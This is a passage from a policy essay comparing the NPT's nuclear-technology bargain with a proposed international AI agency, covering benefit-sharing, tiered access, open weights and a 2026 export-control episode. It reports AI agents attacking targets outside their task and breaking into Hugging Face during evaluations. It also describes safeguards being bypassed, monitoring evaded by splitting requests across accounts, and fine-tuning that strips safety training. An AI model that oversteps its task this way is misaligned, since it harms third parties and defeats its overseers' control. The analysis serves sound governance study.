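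A state could meet the condition without signing the NPT, but states usually met it by joining. Between the mid-1970s and 1992, suppliers went from selling peaceful nuclear technology to almost anyone to mostly withholding it from states outside the treaty. If access to this technology drew states into the treaty, the effect should be strongest after this change and among countries that wanted to buy reactors.

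### Whether the promise brought states in

Exclusive benefits are a poor explanation for why the early members joined. The treaty could take effect only after its three depositary governments and 40 other states had ratified it, which happened by 5 March 1970 (IAEA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1970). At least 43 states had therefore joined four years before India's test, when an outsider could still buy a reactor on easier terms than a member. Some may have expected suppliers to favour members later. Most of them probably joined because they had no plans for a bomb and hoped their neighbours would also promise not to build one.

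South Korea offers better evidence that benefits influenced states. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, while it was trying to buy a power reactor from Canada, which had made ratification a condition of the sale. But South Korea also depended on American troops for its defence, and the United States was pressing it hard to give up any idea of acquiring nuclear weapons. The reactor sale may well explain why the government ratified that spring, but South Korea might still have joined without it.

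Egypt signed the treaty on the day it opened in July 1968 but waited more than twelve years to ratify it. The main reason was Israel, which had not signed and which Egypt believed was building nuclear weapons. Egypt badly wanted power reactors and had discussed buying them from the United States, but no offer of civilian technology persuaded it to ratify during the 1970s.

Several things had changed by February 1981, when Egypt ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Egypt had made peace with Israel in 1979, which reduced the danger of another war even though Israel kept its nuclear weapons. It had moved from the Soviet to the American side of the Cold War and was receiving large amounts of American military and economic aid. It also had a new plan for nuclear power, and its preferred Western suppliers now expected customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Within months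 of ratifying, Egypt signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States.

The reactors probably did influence when Egypt joined the treaty, which partly supports Stafford and Trager's argument. But the same benefit had failed to persuade Egypt while it was still at war with Israel, and it seems to have worked only once peace had made the treaty less risky to join. Egypt's later history also weakens the claim that benefits keep states in. Egypt dropped its reactor plans after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and did not start building a power reactor until 2022, with Russian help, so it remained a member for about 41 years without the main thing it had hoped to get. American aid was one reason to stay. Egypt also used its membership to campaign for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which it could not have done as credibly from outside.

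When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were left in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed with the United States and Russia to send the warheads to Russia, which would compensate it for their uranium with fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations. Ukraine joined the NPT that December.

The fuel mattered to Ukraine, which relied heavily on nuclear electricity and could not pay its energy bills. But it was payment for valuable uranium, so it was civilian nuclear assistance only in a loose sense. Ukraine also received American money to dismantle the missiles, relief from some of its debts to Russia, and signed assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders.

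Pressure mattered at least as much. Washington and Moscow both wanted the warheads removed, and Ukraine's leaders feared isolation while they needed loans and recognition. Keeping the weapons would have meant building a system to control and maintain them during an economic collapse. Many Ukrainians had turned against anything nuclear after Chernobyl, and in 1990, before independence, their parliament had declared that the country would not have nuclear weapons. Parliament nevertheless resisted giving up the weapons for much of 1993, largely because members feared Russia and wanted firmer security guarantees than anyone would offer. Their fear proved justified when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

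Security came first for both Egypt and Ukraine. Egypt would not ratify until it felt safer, and Ukraine's hardest negotiations were about its borders. A supplier of reactor fuel could make a decision easier but could do little about a threat from a neighboring country.

Statistical studies provide only limited evidence on whether the bargain won members. Gibbons (2020) addresses the question most directly. According to Stafford and Trager's account of her findings, the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join the NPT, because after 1974 most major suppliers made their assistance conditional on non-proliferation agreements. This finding fits the cases of South Korea and Egypt, but it does not establish what share of the treaty's members joined for this reason.

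Much of the other research that Stafford and Trager cite is instead about whether states that receive civilian help become more likely to seek weapons. Fuhrmann (2009) finds that states in the NPT are less likely to start a weapons programme. But a government that has no interest in the bomb gives up almost nothing by signing, so it is more likely to join. Membership could therefore be strongly associated with restraint even if the treaty restrained nobody. If the treaty did restrain its members, the inspections might be the reason, and the shared technology might have contributed nothing.

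A more direct test would be to check whether countries planning power reactors began joining faster than other countries once the suppliers changed their rules to withhold sales from outsiders. But the countries that wanted reactors were also richer, more capable of building weapons and more likely to be US allies under pressure from Washington to join, so a difference in joining dates would still have several possible explanations.

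For most members, then, the accession record only weakly supports the view in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the IAEA's help with peaceful nuclear energy encourages states to participate.

### The complaint about suppliers, and the Indian exemption

Many developing countries regard the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a way of taking back what the NPT promised. Article IV gives every member an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", but a small group of exporters decided which technologies they would not sell, without consulting most of the treaty's members. A country that had accepted inspectors at every site might still find nobody willing to sell it an enrichment plant, although the treaty does not prohibit enrichment. It would then depend on the same exporters for fuel.

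The suppliers reply that the right in Article IV applies only "in conformity with Articles I and II", and that an enrichment plant can bring its owner within weeks or months of a bomb. They argue that the "fullest possible exchange" cannot include exchanges that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Members also have to make sure that what they sell is under safeguards, and they need common rules to do it because customers would otherwise go to the least careful seller. The suppliers add that all nuclear trade depends on the confidence their rules create, and that most countries can buy fuel more cheaply than they can make it.

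The suppliers' position is a defensible reading of the treaty, which does not oblige any government to sell a particular item. But their argument gives exporters a great deal of discretion over what counts as dangerous, and the states that want to buy have no vote. Those states are still asking to share in the benefits of nuclear technology. G77 (2026), for example, calls for developing countries to be able to participate in and benefit from international cooperation on fusion energy.

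The restrictions that members resent also gave membership its commercial value. While suppliers sold to any country that accepted inspectors at a single reactor, joining brought no special access. Once suppliers refused to sell to non-members, membership became worth something to a country that wanted reactors. The supplier governments then used their cartel to deny some items to members as well, which reduced the benefit of joining.

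The exemption for India made access to nuclear trade less exclusive to members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India has nuclear weapons and has never signed the treaty. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan for civil nuclear cooperation in July 2005, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let its members trade with India. India could then import uranium and reactors on terms that suppliers had refused to countries in its position for sixteen years.

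The suppliers that backed the exemption argued that India would keep its weapons whatever they did. In return for trade, India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and keep tight control over its exports. Supporters also pointed to India's fairly good record of not spreading weapons technology, and to the coal it would burn if it could not expand nuclear power. They thought partial inspections were better than leaving India outside the system for another thirty years.

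Critics answered that India had obtained the main commercial benefit of Article IV without accepting Article II. A country such as Brazil, which had eventually given up the nuclear option and joined, might conclude that it should have held out longer. Pakistan soon asked for similar treatment but did not get it. India's size, growing market and usefulness to Washington as a counterweight to China had evidently mattered a good deal, and Pakistan could not match them.

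No member left the treaty in protest at India's exemption. This suggests that most were not staying for exclusive access to nuclear trade, since suppliers had just shown that a large enough country could have that trade without joining. It may also show that few members thought they could win the same exemption, which had taken India a nuclear arsenal, a market of a billion people and a 34-year wait. The exemption probably harmed the treaty's reputation for fairness more than its membership.

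### What the benefits contributed

Benefits alone were not enough in any of these cases. South Korea had an American alliance to protect, Egypt waited for peace, and Ukraine faced pressure from both nuclear superpowers. India did without most nuclear trade for decades and kept its weapons. Brazil and Argentina also stayed out for years after suppliers tightened their rules. They joined in the 1990s, after elected governments had replaced military ones and the two countries had opened their nuclear sites to each other's inspectors.

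Benefits did contribute for a smaller number of states that wanted power reactors, could not build them alone and faced suppliers who had agreed to insist on the same conditions. Access to reactors affected when these states joined the NPT and perhaps, at the margin, whether they did. Reactor sales had this effect because buyers needed something very expensive that only a few sellers could supply. Training in cancer treatment had no such effect because IAEA members could get it whether or not they had signed the NPT.

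The most important effect of promising peaceful nuclear technology was probably to make the treaty legitimate. Stafford and Trager's account is strongest on the negotiations of 1967 and 1968. Even Swango, who rejects the idea that the treaty was a bargain over technology, accepts that allies and non-aligned states said they could not join a discriminatory system without getting something in return. Governments would have struggled to defend at home a treaty that let five countries keep the bomb and gave their own country nothing. The promises of peaceful technology and disarmament talks made the treaty easier to defend, even in countries that never bought a reactor.

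This kind of legitimacy can persuade governments to accept a treaty, but it leaves them with a grievance if the promised benefits turn out to be small. Members had one obvious chance to use that grievance, in May 1995, when the treaty came up for renewal after 25 years. They could have extended it for a fixed period and demanded more in return for the next extension, but they extended it indefinitely. The hardest bargaining was about disarmament and the Middle East, which suggests that even the states with complaints about technology cared more about weapons.

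An AI agency modelled on the IAEA's technical cooperation programme would therefore copy the part of the nuclear bargain that did the least to recruit members. The nearest equivalent to a reactor sale is access to large-scale computing or to a restricted model, and suppliers would have to refuse these consistently to states outside the agency. Nuclear suppliers took about two decades to do this, even though governments had controlled the technology from the beginning. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies lead AI development, that much of the knowledge is public and that the technology was in wide commercial use from an early stage. If Indonesia had not signed, for example, American and Chinese cloud companies would both have to turn away paying customers there.

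The legitimating role would be easier to reproduce. If Washington and Beijing drafted a treaty that let them keep building frontier models and barred everyone else from starting, other governments would probably object much as they did in 1967. Getting such a treaty through the General Assembly might require a promise to share the benefits. The drafters would be wise to attach an amount and a date to that promise, because the states that accepted Article IV are still arguing about what "fullest possible" means.

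## Whether peaceful assistance spreads dangerous capability

The bargain assumes that an agency can share useful AI capabilities without also sharing dangerous ones. Governments have tried to separate the two in nuclear technology for about seventy years. They failed badly at least once, and political scientists still disagree about how typical that failure was.

### India's research reactor

In 1956, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States sold India the heavy water for it. India promised both governments that it would use them only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not exist yet, so no inspectors could check. The reactor started running near Bombay in 1960. It made isotopes for medicine and gave Indian engineers practice, as Canada had intended. It also made plutonium, which forms in the fuel of any uranium reactor. India built its own plant to extract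 the plutonium, and in May 1974 it set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert.

The Indian government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its word. The claim had some basis, because the NPT itself offered its members the benefits of peaceful explosions. Canada rejected the claim and stopped its nuclear assistance to India.

Canada had relied on India's promise of peaceful use when it supplied a reactor that made medical isotopes and bomb material at the same time. But India might well have tested a bomb without that reactor. It had a motive, having lost a border war to China in 1962 and seen China test a bomb in 1964, and its engineers later built a larger research reactor themselves. Canada's help probably saved India some years, which is a bad result for a peaceful programme, but less serious than giving a country a weapon it could never have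 made.

### Whether nuclear help leads to weapons programmes

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examines many countries, not just India, and finds that peaceful nuclear help makes them more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to get them. It uses data on more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. It finds the strongest link in countries that also face security threats. This is consistent with help working as a temptation, since a frightened leader is more likely to order a bomb if the country already has the physicists and a reactor.

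Fuhrmann's analysis of peaceful nuclear assistance includes help that looks innocuous, such as training scientists. If even that raises the risk of spreading weapons capability, an agency can hardly offer any nuclear assistance safely.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to the article the following year in *Correspondence*. Kroenig's own research links the spread of weapons more narrowly to "sensitive" assistance, meaning bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. On that view, suppliers could teach physics and sell reactors at much lower risk if they withheld those few items.

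Both findings could mislead, because a country that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for peaceful help. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries secretly want nuclear weapons, and that 16 of those 20 obtain help, as do 16 of the other 80. The help has no effect, and a quarter of the countries that want weapons, but none of the others, eventually start a weapons programme. Four of the 32 countries with help will then start one, or 12.5%, compared with one of the 68 without it, or 1.5%. A researcher who compared the two groups would find the countries with help more than eight times as likely to start a programme, even though the help made no difference.

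Suppliers also choose whom to help. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, which studies the same kind of agreements, finds that suppliers favour their allies, their enemies' enemies and, if they are democracies, other democracies. An enemy's enemy probably has dangerous neighbours and its own reasons to want a bomb, while an ally may have less need of one if a nuclear power has promised to defend it. The choice of recipients could therefore make help look more or less dangerous than it is. Researchers can allow for rivalries and recent military disputes, but they have no data set that records what leaders privately wanted.

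In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's national technical cooperation projects from 1972 to 2010. Countries with weapons programmes took part in more projects overall than other countries, and in many more on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes finding and processing uranium. Other countries took part in slightly more medical and industrial projects. A general interest in nuclear technology might explain the higher total, but it does not readily explain this difference in the type of project. Brown and Kaplow call the link between fuel-cycle help and the pursuit of weapons significant both statistically and in size.

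Brown and Kaplow's examples show how peaceful nuclear assistance could contribute to a weapons programme. North Korea received about $400,000 of help with uranium prospecting between 1987 and 1994. A former IAEA inspector told them that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources developed with the agency's help. One inspector's recollection is weak evidence, but uranium that a government finds for a power station can equally be used for a bomb.

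The main weakness is again that the direction of causation is unclear. Brown and Kaplow think it probably runs both ways, since a government that already had a weapons programme would ask for this kind of project. They argue that the help contributes to proliferation in either case. This is true if the help made a programme faster or cheaper, but a country that would have found its uranium anyway gained very little.

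The finding is mildly encouraging for the prospect of separating safe assistance from risky assistance. Fuel-cycle projects cost about $6.6 million in 2010, less than 6% of project spending, so the IAEA could have dropped them without affecting its work on cancer treatment or crops. But the IAEA was not well organised to find risky projects. Former officials told Brown and Kaplow that before 2005 its safeguards department reviewed projects only afterwards. The US government flagged 1,565 projects as possible risks between 1998 and 2006, and it had received only a title for 97% of them.

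Refusing projects also draws political objections. The IAEA's board cancelled or suspended some projects in Iran, but the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* reports that Cuba, Indonesia and other developing countries complained that the programme was becoming a political tool.

### Why power stations have rarely led to bombs

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) asks whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had a power reactor running or under construction and never pursued a bomb. They include Japan, Sweden and Ukraine. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it started a weapons programme, and scholars dispute whether it ever meant to build a weapon.

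Miller then compares countries year by year from 1954 to 2000. In a given year, a country with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20% for a country without one. The difference rests on few cases, since the rates imply only about four new programmes in countries with reactors and 11 in countries without. If only working reactors count, the comparison reverses, to 0.17% with a reactor and 0.25% without, and the 0.17% reflects a single country.

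Countries that build reactors are also richer and have more industry, which makes a bomb easier to build. Once Miller allows for this, the odds that a country with a reactor running or under construction seeks weapons in a given year are 1.4 times those of a country without one, but the estimate is far from statistically significant. For a country that starts with a 0.2% chance each year, that difference would raise the chance of a weapons programme over thirty years from about 5.8% to about 8.1%. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplies the odds by 7.24. Most of Miller's other models give a small negative effect for reactors.

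A nuclear power programme did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Four of the nine countries that pursued weapons alongside a power programme got them, as did three of the eight that pursued them without one. This result depends on counting North Korea, whose energy programme existed mostly on paper, as a country without one. If it is counted as having one, the figures become five of ten with a programme and two of seven without.

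About 15 new weapons programmes in half a century are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Miller concedes that this limits the tests, but points out that most of the estimates are small and negative, which does not fit the usual fear. His measure also leaves out research reactors because he is studying power stations. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor, so his result cannot show that peaceful assistance in general is safe. Fuhrmann's measure, by contrast, is too broad. More than 20 countries in that data set signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor, so some of the assistance it counts may have been little more than a signed agreement.

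Miller's explanation is more useful to an AI agency than his estimates. He argues that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but also attracts spies and inspectors and makes the country dependent on foreign fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country caught building a bomb could therefore lose much of its electricity. Israel, North Korea and Iraq after 1981 all made a great deal of progress toward a bomb in secret, without a working power programme.

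Suppliers created many of these restraints because they feared that reactors would lead to bombs. In the 1970s, the United States stopped proposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or tightened their terms. Sharing power stations turned out to be fairly safe partly because suppliers refused to share the enrichment and reprocessing plants that would have made it dangerous.

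Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hold back a developing country's capacity to build weapons. For example, physicists who train and make contacts abroad could take jobs there. Their emigration would help non-proliferation, but it is not what donors want when they fund fellowships.

The evidence best supports the view that help with the steps closest to a bomb is risky, while supplying reactors and training under inspection probably adds a modest risk at most. There are too few cases to say exactly how much. This would be somewhat reassuring for an AI agency only if it could identify the AI equivalent of an enrichment plant and persuade every supplier to withhold it.

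### When rivals can share safety technology

Even safety technology can be hard to share, though it looks like the easiest thing to share because both sides want fewer accidents. Ding (2024) studied cases in which the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and cases in which it failed to. The outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other, according to the account of Ding's work in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Engineers have to work closely together to pass on a complex technology, which risks exposing both sides' secrets.

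The permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a warhead without a code, shows the difference between sharing an idea and sharing a design. American officials publicly described the basic idea in the early 1960s, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would copy it. Soviet engineers could design their own lock from the idea alone. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the United States reportedly refused because explaining a modern lock would have revealed how its warheads worked.

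Trust between states can also disappear. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but rivalry has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from the two countries still met there in July 2026.

An AI agency could probably share accident reports and general methods for testing models, even between rivals. Testing methods that require looking inside the model, and a company's system for protecting its weights from theft, would be much harder to share. Chinese engineers, for example, could not help an American company secure its data centre without learning how the data centre works.

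### How AI differs from nuclear technology

Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is digital, hard to detect, developed by private companies and useful throughout the economy. Hatz replies that a nuclear policy can be instructive even if it would fail for AI, because we can learn from the reason it would fail. Several proposals in the review treat advanced chips as the equivalent of fissile material, since both are physical and come from few suppliers, but the comparison is much weaker for the models that run on the chips.

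| | Fissile material and reactors | Advanced chips | Open weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Slow and expensive | Only a few factories can make them | Instant and almost free | The user gets no copy, but a thief might |
| Detection | Inspectors can measure material and visit sites | Large data centres are hard to hide, small shipments easy | Very hard on a private machine | The provider can see every request |
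| Recall | Contracts can require return, if the owner cooperates | Difficult after delivery | Impossible | Immediate |
| Ownership | Mostly governments and regulated utilities | Mostly companies | Anyone who downloads them | Mostly companies |
| Range of uses | Power, medicine, research and weapons | Most kinds of computing | Very wide, and the user can change the model | Wide, within the provider's limits |

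A model's range of uses may matter even more than the fact that it can be copied. Nuclear inspectors can measure the difference between reactor fuel and weapons material. Most power reactors use uranium containing about 3% to 5% uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, while a weapon generally uses about 90%. Models have no such physical boundary, because a medical student and a terrorist can use the same weights to learn about a virus. An agency therefore has to look at what users are doing, which is harder to measure than enrichment.

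An agency could partly guard against spreading dangerous capability by limiting how many chips it supplies. A few hundred chips could run a model for a country's clinics but could not train a new frontier model in any reasonable time, so an agency could supply that many and be fairly confident that it was not creating another competitor. But the same chips could run a dangerous model that somebody else had trained, so the limit works only as long as the recipient cannot get the weights of such a model.

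An AI model's weights and the ideas behind it may leak even if the developer never publishes them. According to Hatz, Ord (2022) notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, and concludes that key ideas about AI would leak even under that level of secrecy. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories before it could use what its spies had learned, whereas a thief with a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it.

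### Tiers, monitoring and finished applications

An agency could try to share the benefits of AI without the dangers by giving users different levels of access, monitoring what they do, or providing a finished application instead of a general model. It would probably need to do all three.

With tiered access, the provider offers several versions of one model. Anyone can use a version that refuses dangerous requests. A hospital or university that proves its identity and explains its purpose gets fewer refusals. A few users with a strong need and good security get the full capability. The agency could check applicants from its member states, since an American company knows little about which laboratories in Ghana are reliable.

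Whether peaceful assistance spreads dangerous capability depends on the agency judging recipients correctly. A trustworthy laboratory can employ a dishonest technician or lose control of its password. Governments are harder still to classify, because the officials who protect their networks may work alongside those who break into other countries' networks. Refusing a member state's security service would probably cause a dispute, but the agency would find it hard to trust the service completely.

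Monitoring lets the provider correct some of these mistakes. Software screens each request, blocks the plainly dangerous ones and sends doubtful ones to a person, who can close the account. But almost all requests are harmless, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose an agency's users make ten million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and the software catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 50,000 harmless requests, more than 500 for every dangerous one it catches. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the agency will need more than 500 reviewers working eight hours a day.

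A patient attacker can also divide a dangerous project into requests that look ordinary and spread them over several accounts. Many honest users don't want to be monitored either. A health ministry may not want foreign reviewers to read questions about its patients, and a defence ministry will not let them read its requests.

Sharing a finished application avoids some of this risk. Software that checks photographs of the eye for signs of disease is useful to a clinic but of little use to a terrorist. It is safest if its developers trained a small model for that task alone, because the model then has no other abilities. An application built on a general model may still have other abilities, and a clever user may find a way to reach them.

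A drawback of narrow applications is that someone other than the recipient decides what they do. Kenya's engineers could adapt a general model to read land records, but they could not do the same with an eye-screening program. Many governments want to build their own tools, and a list of approved applications would not let them. Some applications are also dangerous in themselves. A program that predicts which molecules will poison a patient can help a chemist avoid them, but a chemist can also use it to find poisons.

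### A model that finds software flaws

A model that finds flaws in software is a hard case because the same ability is both useful and dangerous. A bank could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its systems, but a criminal could use it to find the same weaknesses and break in.

The provider can give defenders a head start by restricting a new model. If open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, defenders might have roughly that long before attackers get something similar. Suppose the new model finds 100 serious flaws in software that banks and clinics around the world use, and the software's makers repair 80 of them in four months. A national bank with a good technical staff installs 90% of the repairs, which closes 72 flaws and leaves 28. A network of rural clinics with one overworked technician installs 30%, which closes 24 and leaves 76. When attackers get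 a similar model, the clinics will be badly exposed, although they had the same head start as the bank.

An agency might therefore help the clinics more by paying for technicians than by providing access to the model. It could also keep the model and share only the results. A member would submit its software, and the agency would run the model on it and return a list of repairs. This works well for software that only the member uses. But most organisations build on the same free components, so a flaw in one country's hospital system is often present in other countries' systems too. The agency would have to tell the makers of the component first and trust its staff and members not to use the information in the meantime. Even after a repair is published, attackers can study it to find the flaw in systems that have not installed it.

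Companies already offer tiered access to such models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The generally released version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes plans to widen access through its Daybreak programme.

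Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute suggest why the safeguards around the model matter. The institute ran an early version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, without being asked, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3%. OpenAI can keep its filters on while it hosts the model, but if it published the weights, anyone could run the model without them.

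Hosting a model does not guarantee control of it, though. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. No customer had misused the agents. Tiered access limits who may use a model, so it does not prevent harm that a model causes during its developer's own testing.

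### Whether restricting open weights makes people safer

These examples seem to favour keeping the weights of capable models private. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights can instead reduce safety, because people who lose access to open models will keep using AI somewhere with less supervision. Gomes does not claim that open models are safe.

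Gomes expects some to use unapproved tools secretly, and others to depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Poorer countries have few good alternatives, since only 39 countries host public cloud sites and only 30 of those have the processors AI needs. An open model lets a country without such processors run a small system on ordinary machines and adapt it to its own language. If that option disappears, the country has to send its data abroad or do without AI.

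Gomes also thinks that restriction targets the wrong thing. Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safety training with as few as ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. This worked on a hosted model as well as an open one because the provider let customers adapt the hosted model, so keeping the weights private would not have prevented it.

This is a good argument against letting customers adapt hosted models without checks, but a much weaker one for publishing weights. The provider of a hosted model can test what a customer has made, refuse to run it and close the account, and nobody can do any of those things once the weights are public.

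The evidence that restrictions push people elsewhere is also weaker than it first appears. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that buyers can evade export controls, but they might have bought many more chips if the trade had been legal. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Anyone could use those tools, whereas a model that its developer has never released is harder to get, and users who can't get it must settle for a less capable one. The more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025 are better evidence of how freely developers publish than of what happens when they stop.

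The argument is strongest for ordinary models and for restrictions that only one country imposes. If the United States banned the release of models like those Chinese companies kept publishing, users in Brazil would switch to the Chinese ones, and American developers would lose customers and any influence over how those customers used AI, without making anyone safer. If both countries restricted only the few models with extreme capabilities, users would have no comparable model to switch to. Gomes accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks from such capabilities, and says the reduction depends on offering people a supervised alternative.

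Gomes compares open weights to encryption software, which the United States tried and failed to keep from foreigners in the 1990s, rather than to uranium centrifuges. The comparison fits released weights, since anyone can copy them, but it fits unreleased weights less well. A competent programmer could write strong encryption at home, but very few organisations can train a frontier model. A developer that keeps a model private for six months can still publish it later, but it cannot undo a release. That is a strong reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, although people who could have used the model go without it in the meantime.

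Gomes proposes controlling the hardware instead. New chips would keep a tamper-resistant record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved copies and report regularly to an authority. Developers could then publish weights more freely, because the chips would enforce the rules. Gomes admits that older chips would go on working for years without these controls. A more awkward problem is that Gomes's own evidence includes models small enough to run on consumer computers. Controls on data-centre chips would not cover laptops, so they would help least with the small models that poorer countries find easiest to use.

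An agency can start sharing before the whole dispute is settled. Before giving members an open model, it could test the model with the safety training removed, since some recipients will remove it, and compare the result with the most capable open model already available. If the new model would help an attacker only slightly more than the existing one, the agency could publish it and let Brazilian or Kenyan engineers adapt it as they liked. If the new model was clearly more dangerous, the agency should offer it only through hosted access, even if members would prefer their own copies.

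## Whether the promised benefits would keep coming

A state that closes its frontier AI programme can't quickly rebuild it, because its researchers take other jobs and its chips go out of date. The supplier that promised benefits in return gives up much less, since it can stop sharing whenever it likes. This is a commitment problem. Both sides might gain from a lasting deal, but the state has to act first, knowing that the supplier may later have reasons to break its promise and that nobody can punish it for doing so.

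### What an unreliable promise is worth

In the earlier illustration, a state joined because extra safety worth 1 plus shared benefits worth 7, minus a compliance cost of 5, gave it 3, more than its outside option of 2. If the benefits are only 60% likely to continue, their expected value is 0.6 × 7 = 4.2. Joining is then worth 1 + 4.2 − 5 = 0.2, which is less than 2, so the state stays out. To change that, the agency would have to make the benefits at least 86% likely to continue, or raise their value from 7 to 10.

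This assumes that the state keeps following the rules after the benefits stop. It could leave instead, but its outside option may no longer be worth 2 if it has closed its only good laboratory.

The agency also needs members to keep the rules after joining, so a state that cheats must be likely to lose its benefits. In the illustration, a cheat saves the 5 and loses the 1, for a gain of 4. Since the benefits are worth 7, cheating must lower the chance of keeping them by at least 57 percentage points to offset that gain (0.57 × 7 is about 4). If honest members always receive their benefits, a cheat can have at most a 43% chance of keeping them. If domestic politics in the supplier state reduces an honest member's chance to 86%, a cheat's chance can be at most 29%. States have little reason to comply if the supplier cuts them off at random or never cuts anyone off.

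A supplier might stop providing benefits for reasons unrelated to the recipient's conduct, such as an election, a trade dispute or a security scare. In Stafford and Trager's model, a state that is behind in the AI race can respond to a broken promise by racing again, but Malawi cannot make that threat.

### The suspension of June 2026

The American company Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to deny both versions to every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable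 5* (2026). The company switched both off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Which customers had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both versions | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposed export controls | None |
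| 26 June | The department approved a list of users for Mythos 5 | Mythos 5: over 100 US companies and federal agencies, once reconnected. Fable 5: none |
| 30 June to 1 July | The department lifted the controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic restored it | Fable 5: the public worldwide. Mythos 5: approved US organisations |
| By 10 September | Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Mythos 5: ENISA as well |

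The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including one of OpenAI's, could do the same. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration thought Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the problem sound minor, but outsiders have had little to check its account against because the government's letter gave no details of the danger.

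The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds its legal basis uncertain. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. But people who use a hosted model send questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the order in court on 23 June. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American export control on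 a particular frontier model.

Over 100 American institutions were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The approval covered their foreign employees, so a French engineer at an approved American firm could use the model while French institutions were still waiting. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

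Anthropic says the government lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, while S&P Global calls the reversal partial. Either way, foreign institutions could not count on Mythos 5. ENISA got it more than three months after Anthropic first proposed access, and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The export controls explain only part of that delay, because the two sides also spent months arguing about the type and scope of access.

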